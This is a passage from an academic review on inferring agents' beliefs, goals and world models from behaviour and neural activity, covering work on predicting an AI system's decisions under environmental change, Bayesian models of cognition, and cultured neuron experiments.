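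The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it, perhaps without knowing that it has done so. It only needs to know the true probabilities in advance. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals referred only to its observations might not need to know them at all. The observer must also already know the hidden states to mention them in a goal, but when the agent is an animal or a person, the observer is often trying to find those states.

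Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this problem by using bets on what the agent will observe. If an agent bets at even odds that a cue is right, the observer learns only that the agent thinks the cue is right more than half the time. To estimate how often the agent thinks the cue is right, the observer can have it choose between the same bet and lotteries with different known chances of winning. Suppose the lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that thinks the cue is right 90% of the time prefers the bet to every lottery except the 95% one. It chooses the bet in nine of the ten comparisons, so the estimate is 0.9.

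Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where K is the number of lotteries and δ is now the agent's average failure rate. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average failure rate of 1%.

Such bets can distinguish the trusting rat from the hungry rat, although both followed a single cue equally often in an earlier example. Both options offer the same prize, so its value doesn't affect which is better. The trusting rat is indifferent when the lottery's chance of winning is 0.9, and the hungry rat when it is 0.7. The observer has to look for these points rather than use Nayebi's formula, which averages the agent's choices over all the lotteries and assumes that mistakes are rare. Under the softmax rule used for these rats, the formula would give 0.68 and 0.65, which are wrong and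 almost equal.

### Testing a recovered model on new goals

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, tested whether a recovered model is accurate enough to use for goals the agent never had. They used both the agents' behaviour and their Q-values, which are estimates of the long-term reward from each action in each state. A researcher can read Q-values from a program but not from an animal.

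The Bellman equation, used earlier for foraging, links the Q-values to the rewards and the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning program usually adjusts its Q-values until they fit its experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues keep the Q-values fixed and adjust a model of the environment until the equation holds. They need several goals because a single one can leave the model ambiguous. In a maze with one goal, two places at the same distance from it have the same value, so an action has the same Q-value whichever of the two it leads to. Adding a second goal that is nearer to one of them removes this ambiguity.

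One of their simulated agents controlled a two-jointed arm and had learned to move the fingertip to four positions. The researchers extracted the agent's model and used it to plan for three new goals: a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular pair of joint speeds. The plans were nearly optimal for all three. This is impressive, especially for the speeds, because the agent's rewards had never depended on speed.

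In a second task, a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill. One agent learned to reach four positions and another learned to reach four speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment. Agents with different goals may learn almost the same model, including its mistakes, although the extraction method could have introduced some of the shared errors.

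This is good evidence that a recovered model can be accurate beyond the goals used to recover it. But Letcher and colleagues did not test whether the model predicts the agent's behaviour, because they used a separate program to make the new plans and did not compare them with what the original agent would do. An agent that has learned to reach four positions may have no way of using the same knowledge to reach a given speed. Their method also doesn't cover tasks with hidden states, such as the T-maze.

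### When the environment changes

A new goal does not change the rules of the environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict when those rules do change. The observer can only watch the AI system, but knows what the system sees, how often each decision leads to each result, and how good each result is for the system. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system chooses whatever its model predicts will be best, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the familiar environment.

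The system's model in this work is a structural causal model. It specifies how each variable depends on other variables and on unobserved factors, so it also implies what would happen if an outside intervention set one of the variables to a particular value.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table shows the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, where 1 is a good outcome. Models A and B are two models the AI might have.

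| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Results without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without the drug, both models predict that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prefers treatment 1 whichever model it has. With the drug, model A predicts success rates of 20% and 80%, so an AI with that model still chooses treatment 1. Model B predicts 80% and 40%, so an AI with that model switches to treatment 0. An observer who had only watched the AI treat patients without the drug could not tell whether it would switch, however many patients they had seen it treat.

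The observer can still work out a range for the difference the AI expects between the treatments. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Among them, treatment 1 succeeds more often, by a margin equal to 20% of all patients. The observer doesn't know what the AI expects for the remaining 60%, so after the change the AI may expect treatment 1 to be better by as much as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, or worse by as much as 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Bellot and colleagues express this as two lower bounds, −0.4 for the advantage of treatment 1 over 0 and −0.8 for the advantage of treatment 0 over 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other's advantage were above zero.

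### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible for a change that fixes a variable at a known value z. In the simplest case, the outcome Y is either 0 or 1 and the AI has no other information about the patient. The observer can then rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P(Y = 1, z | d) > P(Y = 1, z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

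The left-hand side counts d's successes only in cases that already had the value z. The right-hand side counts d*'s successes in those cases and adds every other case, as if d* would succeed in all of them. Suppose 80% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The left-hand side is then 0.8 and the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the AI must choose treatment 1. The more common a situation was before a change makes it universal, the easier the AI's choice is to predict.

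If the condition fails, there are always two models that fit all the data but imply different best decisions. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no data can rule out any decision. Information about the new patients can help a little. If the observer knows that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, the two lower bounds in the example are −0.55 and −1.

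Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's predictions for the familiar environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 widen to −0.55 and −0.88. They also allow the AI to pursue its own idea of health instead of the official measure. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases that the official measure counts as good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. The observer can therefore still infer something when the assumptions are slightly wrong, although in this example the observer could infer little even under the original assumptions.

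An observer can narrow the range with behaviour from environments where part of the change has already happened, or with knowledge of the causal structure. For example, if no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the outcome, the results for patients with a blood pressure of 1 would apply to everyone who took the drug. Treatment 1 would then work for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the observer could predict treatment 1. But if the AI's model didn't include this assumption, the observer could still mispredict the AI, even if the assumption were true of the patients.

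### Why the two results differ

Setting the AI's goals would not solve the medical example, so the fact that only one observer can set goals does not explain the difference. The hospital records blood pressure and the outcome together after each treatment, and models A and B give every combination of the two the same probability. An observer who varied the AI's goals would recover those probabilities and still not know which model the AI had.

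The more important difference is between a new goal and a new environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal in an unchanged environment. But an agent generally can't tell from them whether one of two simultaneous variables affects the other, which matters when something outside the system changes one of them.

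If giving the second drug were one of the AI's own actions, its effects would be among the transition probabilities, and suitable goals could reveal what the AI expected. The observer could also test the AI in many altered environments. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that any agent performing well across a family of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. The observer would have to make many changes in advance, which may be practical in a simulator but is much harder in a hospital.

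The assumptions about competence also differ. Richens and colleagues allow the agent to fail often but need it to handle long goals. Bellot and colleagues assume an agent that knows the familiar environment perfectly and always makes the best choice by its own model. Their negative results therefore don't come from noisy behaviour or too little data. An observer of a real system would usually be in a worse position.

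### Does an AI system consider its decisions fair or harmless?

Some definitions of fairness and harm compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Under one, a decision is fair to someone if they would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if a decision is fair in this sense according to the AI's own model.

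Suppose 70% of one group do well under a certain decision. The AI's model may imply that everyone in this group would have done well as members of the other group, that no one would have, or anything in between. The gap between that share and the actual 70% can therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the actual percentage, the range includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the AI considers a decision unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, which is too wide to conclude that the AI considers the decision nearly fair.

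The result for harm is less bleak. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harming a patient if the patient does badly under it but would have done well under a default decision. In the medical example without the second drug, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The AI may believe that treatment 1 helps everyone treatment 0 would have helped, and so harms nobody. Or it may believe that the two treatments help entirely different people, so choosing treatment 1 harms 40%.

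The definition implies that the harm is at least the default's success rate minus the chosen decision's success rate, or zero if that is negative. It can't exceed either the default's success rate or the chosen decision's failure rate. If the default works for 90% of patients and the chosen treatment for 60%, a grounded AI's model must therefore imply that the choice harms between 30% and 40% of them. The paper's general formula gives the same range for this example, but it must contain a mistake, because it would put the harm at 100% if both treatments always worked, even though nobody would be worse off.

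An observer who could set the AI's goals would generally not get a more exact answer. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities usually doesn't determine what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. The exception is a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state has only one possible result.

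## Is the recovered model really inside the agent?

A model can predict an agent's behaviour well even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it. To find out whether something does, researchers need evidence beyond a good fit, such as how the agent's behaviour changes while it relearns a task or how its neurons respond.

### Realists and instrumentalists

Realists hold that the agent's brain or mechanism encodes the recovered model. If they are right about the rat in the T-maze, something in its brain represents how much it trusts the cue, and something else represents how much it wants the reward. They therefore expect that some drug or injury could change how much the rat trusts the cue without changing how much it wants the reward. Instrumentalists hold only that the rat behaves as if it used such a model, which is enough to predict its choices but gives no particular reason to expect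 that a drug or injury could change one without the other.

Both views appear in work on the free energy principle, the claim behind active inference that one can describe any system with a stable boundary as minimising variational free energy. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, are realists about neurons grown in a dish, proposing that the cells' activity encodes beliefs and their firing thresholds encode prior beliefs. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, are more cautious and write that a system's internal states will "look as if they track the statistics of external states". Isomura and Friston co-wrote both papers, so the two views do not come from separate groups of researchers.

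Andrews (2021), in *The Math is not the Territory*, argues that the free energy principle is a mathematical structure that describes nothing in the world until a scientist specifies what its terms stand for. On this view, a particular model built with the principle can be wrong, but it is a mistake to ask whether the principle itself is biologically realistic. A related criticism concerns Markov blankets, which are sets of variables given which the inside of a system is statistically independent of the outside. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, accept blankets as a tool for analysing models but deny that the mathematics alone shows that organisms have such boundaries.

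Some supporters of the theory object to the realist picture. In *A Tale of Two Densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020) argue that the generative model's role is to guide action, and that it is not an inner map that mirrors the world's structure.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about Bayesian models in general. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis complained that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looks optimal. They added that simpler non-Bayesian theories often predict the data equally well, and that there was little evidence that neurons calculate in a Bayesian way. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied that year that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what Bayesian models are for.

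The disagreement is partly about levels of explanation. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind has to solve (the computational level) and the procedure it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). They read Griffiths and colleagues as defending Bayesian models at the computational level, as a framework for explaining why people think as they do. A person who considers only the most informative cue is not using Bayes' rule, but a Bayesian model with extreme priors describes the same choices. Xue and Rahnev warn that researchers who find that a Bayesian model fits well are often tempted to conclude that people use the rule itself.

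### Beliefs for any consistent agent

Decision theorists showed long ago that an observer can assign beliefs to an agent without looking inside it. Leonard Savage's representation theorem, from 1954, concerns an agent that ranks every possible action, where an action f leads to an outcome f(s) in each state of the world s. The ranking has to satisfy certain axioms. For example, if the agent prefers one action to a second and the second to a third, it must prefer the first to the third. The agent then prefers f to g exactly when

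Σₛ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σₛ P(s) u(g(s))

for some probabilities P and utilities u. Only one P will do, and u is fixed apart from its zero point and its unit.

This uniqueness depends on Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. The complete class theorem does not make this assumption, so it leaves many combinations of beliefs and losses open. The earlier rat breaks the assumption because it minded missing the reward more on the left than on the right, so more than one combination could again explain its behaviour.

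Even when the axioms hold, the theorem does not show how the agent produces its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign a model and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random. For example, a toy rat that turns left or right on the toss of a fair coin has no beliefs about rewards. An observer can still say that it wants the reward, thinks both sides equally likely and regards the cue as worthless. Under the softmax rule, this account gives each turn a probability of one half, and no other account can predict the rat's turns better.

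Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals, which a coin could not do. But they say their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains information about the world, not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

### When can a machine count as a reasoner?

If observers can look inside a system, they can ask a stricter question, which is whether its internal states change as beliefs should. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, make this precise with an interpretation map, a function ψ that assigns a belief about hidden states to each physical state of a machine. The observer also chooses a model of how hidden states produce the machine's inputs. For a machine without randomness and a hidden state s that stays the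 same, the interpretation is consistent if

ψ(s | x′) = P(o | s) ψ(s | x) / P(o)

Here x is the machine's state before input o, x′ is its state afterwards, and P(o) is the probability of o under the belief assigned to x. The belief assigned to x′ must be the one Bayes' rule gives.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only the number of cues pointing left minus the number pointing right. If cues are correct 90% of the time, an observer can assign a 90% belief in "left" to a count of 1, and 98.8% to a count of 2. Each further cue then changes the count to one whose assigned belief is exactly what Bayes' rule requires.

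But the observer could equally suppose that cues are right 70% of the time, and assign beliefs of 70% and 84.5% to the same counts. These are the beliefs of the trusting rat and the hungry rat from the earlier example. Even an observer who knew every detail of the counter could not tell which set of beliefs it had. Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside the machine might determine this, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

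Consistency still rules out some interpretations. Suppose the counter stops at 3, so that a fourth cue to the left changes nothing. If cues are right 90% of the time, a Bayesian reasoner would become more confident after that cue unless it was already certain. But if we interpret a count of 3 as certainty, the reasoner must stay certain even when contrary cues bring the count back down. The only consistent interpretation is therefore a reasoner that was certain of one side from the start and never changes its mind.

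The definition depends only on the machine's own dynamics, so a consistent reasoner can be wrong about everything in the world around it. The definition is also very strict. If a machine has a finite number of states and noise can move it from any state to any other after any input, only trivial interpretations are possible. A noisy brain might therefore fail to meet the definition even if it followed Bayes' rule closely, and Virgo and colleagues expect approximate inference to need its own consistency equations. Biehl and Virgo later extended the approach from beliefs to goals by requiring a system's actions to be optimal for a POMDP under the beliefs an observer assigns to the system.

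### Does successful control require a model?

In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in Conant and Ashby's theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every situation. Researchers in artificial life have also built many machines that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version of the claim. By their definition, an agent regulates successfully if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. Whenever such a set exists, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs only distinguish what is possible from what is not, without assigning probabilities.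 A related theorem in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) requires the controller to observe everything it controls, which few animals can do.

Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 24°C and on at 20°C. Once it is running, the room is between 20°C and 23°C whenever the heater is on, and between 21°C and 24°C whenever it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs in its two states. A heater that is always on and happens to keep a cold room at 21°C has only one state, and so only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues explain the apparent counterexamples this way, as regulators with trivial models.

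Their position lies between realism and instrumentalism. The observer decides what counts as acceptable and which set of joint states to use, so another observer could assign different beliefs. But the regularities that make an interpretation possible belong to the system. The theorem gives little support to realism, because a belief that can be attributed to every working thermostat is not evidence that agents contain the rich models described in earlier sections.

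### Agents and devices

Another way to decide whether to describe a system as having beliefs and goals is to compare that description with a simpler one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) describes a device by its output for each input, and an agent by what it is trying to optimise. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of description given a system's behaviour, and illustrates the method with objects moving around a small grid.

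Suppose an animal passes five junctions with four exits each, and always takes the exit that leads towards one place. If the animal is a device that follows a table of exits, and every table is equally likely, the probability of these choices is 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024. If it is an agent that takes the shortest route to one of 16 equally likely places, and only one of them explains all five choices, the probability is 1/16. The choices are therefore 64 times more probable under the agent description, so an observer who began with even odds should give that description a probability of 98.5%.

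If the animal had passed the same junction five times, the comparison would have favoured neither description. The device's table would need only one entry, with a probability of 1/4, and the agent description would also give 1/4 if four of the 16 places lay beyond each exit. Evidence of agency comes from behaviour that fits one goal across different situations. Even then, 98.5% is the probability that the agent description is the better of the two, not that the animal's brain contains a goal, since a device with the right table would make the same choices.

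### Testing for the use of Bayes' rule

Xue and Rahnev propose to test whether people use Bayes' rule at the algorithmic level. They call a model "explicit-Bayes" if it applies the rule, even with the wrong priors or rewards. Some models that rely on sampling or predictive coding do not qualify, even though their designers meant them to be Bayesian at the computational level. If the best model of a task applies the rule, that supports the hypothesis that people use the rule in that task.

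In many tasks, the two kinds of model make identical predictions. Suppose a person sees a noisy signal x, which averages −1 for category A and +1 for category B. If both categories are equally common, Bayes' rule favours B whenever x is above 0, so a person who just compares x with a threshold of 0 makes the same choices as a Bayesian. If B is three times as common as A, the Bayesian threshold falls to −0.55 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and to −2.20 when it has a standard deviation of 2. Someone who learned one threshold for the new frequencies and used it at both noise levels would make different choices from a Bayesian.

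For this reason, Xue and Rahnev recommend varying several things at once. Their example is a task in which people judge the tilt of a striped patch under four sets of priors, four reward schemes and four contrasts. The combinations give 64 conditions but leave only a few plausible models.

The most direct evidence so far comes from studies of confidence, in which people report how sure they are of a perceptual decision. Xue and Rahnev cite three comparisons that favoured models that derive confidence from the strength of the evidence without using Bayes' rule. They call these results preliminary, and two of the three come from their own laboratory. They also say that repeated failures of the hypothesis would make it more natural to treat Bayesian models as abstract descriptions of behaviour, but would not refute them at the computational level.

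### Exchanging one prior and cost for another

In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences as a test. Two different pairs of a prior and a cost function are prior–cost metamers if they call for the same best behaviour, just as metamers in colour vision are physically different lights that look the same colour. Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one such pair to the other and looked for changes in their behaviour.

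The two rats with unequal losses show why a change might occur. In the first situation, the reward is equally likely on either side, but missing it costs 2 on the left and 1 on the right. In the second, the reward is on the left with probability 2/3, and missing it costs 1.5 on either side. In both situations, the rat should follow a right-pointing cue if it is correct more than 2/3 of the time. Suppose a rat moves from the first situation to the second and learns the new probabilities before the new costs. It combines a prior of 2/3 with the old costs, so it follows a right-pointing cue only if the cue is correct more than 80% of the time. If the cue is correct 75% of the time, the rat would follow it at first, ignore it for a while, and follow it again after learning the new costs.

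A rat that had learned by trial and error which cues to follow, without separately recording probabilities and costs, would have no reason to change its behaviour, because its old behaviour is still the best available.

Sohn and Jazayeri applied this test to two tasks that researchers had previously explained with Bayesian models. People judged time intervals in one task and adjusted their movements to a rotation of what they saw in the other. They were sensitive to the exchange in the timing task, as the Bayesian account predicts, but not in the rotation task. Bayesian models had therefore fit both tasks well even though people learned them in different ways.

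The positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one. It is hard to see why someone without separate knowledge of the prior and the cost would react to a change that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The negative result has another possible explanation, because a person who updated the prior and the cost at matching speeds would also show no deviation.

### Looking for recovered beliefs in neural activity

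A more direct test is to look for the recovered beliefs in the brain. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* describes a method that first uses inverse rational control to estimate an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Researchers then look for patterns of neural activity that match those beliefs, and check whether the patterns change from moment to moment as the recovered model predicts. Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, said in a Baylor College of Medicine press release (Medical Xpress, 2020) that if they do, researchers can be confident that they have captured the relevant aspects of the brain's computations.

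The second check matters because almost anything that changes during a task can correlate with a belief. In the two-box foraging task, the simulated agent's belief that an emptied box contains food rises to 20%, 34% and 44% over the first three steps, if we ignore the colours. The activity of a neuron that only measured the time since the last meal would also rise, and a researcher could easily convert it into these percentages. But a change in the box's colour should alter a belief at once, and would not affect this neuron.

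The published demonstration used an artificial neural network rather than an animal's brain. In a talk on the work, Pitkow described training the network on a version of the foraging task, recovering its beliefs from its behaviour and then finding the activity that implemented them. This shows that the method can work when researchers can record every unit of the network, but in an animal they record only a small fraction of the neurons. Richens and colleagues raise a further difficulty with methods of this kind. When researchers train a program to read a model out of a network's activity, it may be unclear whether the model was in the network, in the program or partly in both.

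*Metamers and Mixtures* (Haefner, 2025) says it remains unclear whether the Bayesian models that explain behaviour so well can also explain neural activity. Testing this requires one hypothesis about which hidden variable a group of neurons represents and another about how neurons represent a belief. If the test fails, either hypothesis could be wrong.

### Experiments on cultured neurons

Isomura and colleagues tested predictions of the free energy principle on cortical cells from rat embryos, grown on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered pulses that depended on them. Half of these electrodes copied the first source with probability 75% and the second with probability 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Each session had 256 patterns, one per second, and a rest of about four minutes. Across 100 sessions, some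 neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second, although every electrode mixed the two.

The researchers described the cells with a standard network model, in which a neuron's response to the inputs o settles at

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·o + h)))

where w contains the strengths of its connections and h sets its firing threshold. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a source is on in the same form, if w represents the evidence that each input provides and h includes the logarithm of the prior odds. A prior of 80% that the source is on adds 1.39 to h compared with even odds, and a prior of 20% subtracts the same amount.

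Isomura and colleagues used drugs to test whether neurons' excitability acts as a prior. In simulations, a prior of either 80% or 20% disrupted learning, because the true probability was 50%. They gave some cultures bicuculline, which makes neurons more excitable, and others diazepam, which makes them less excitable. Both drugs reduced the cells' specialisation, as predicted. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but a theory that doesn't attribute beliefs to neurons could also predict that they learn poorly when they fire too much or too little.

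In the main test, Isomura and colleagues estimated the initial connections and thresholds from the first ten sessions, then predicted the other 90 sessions without further data. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in the last session. They accept that finding a Bayesian description would not by itself have validated the theory, because one probably exists for any data. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the study the most direct evidence yet in this area.

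The forecast is impressive, but it supports the network model at least as much as the claim about beliefs. Isomura and colleagues had shown that the quantity their network model minimises is mathematically equivalent to variational free energy, so someone who described the cells only in terms of connections and thresholds would have made the same forecast. The researchers also used the model to estimate the connection strengths from the responses, rather than measuring them separately. Every session repeated the same sequence of 256 patterns, so the forecast tested how learning continued, not how the cells would respond to new patterns.

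These cells responded to pulses but did not act on anything, so the experiment recovered a model of perception from neural activity rather than behaviour. In another experiment, from 2022, cultured neurons controlled the paddle in the video game Pong and received unpredictable noise whenever they missed the ball. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues note that nobody knows what such a culture would find rewarding, but that the free energy principle implies it should avoid surprise. They simulated an active inference agent that learned to play in the same way. They took its preferences from the theory, not from the cells' choices. The simulation shows that the cells played as if they had such preferences, which an instrumentalist would readily accept.
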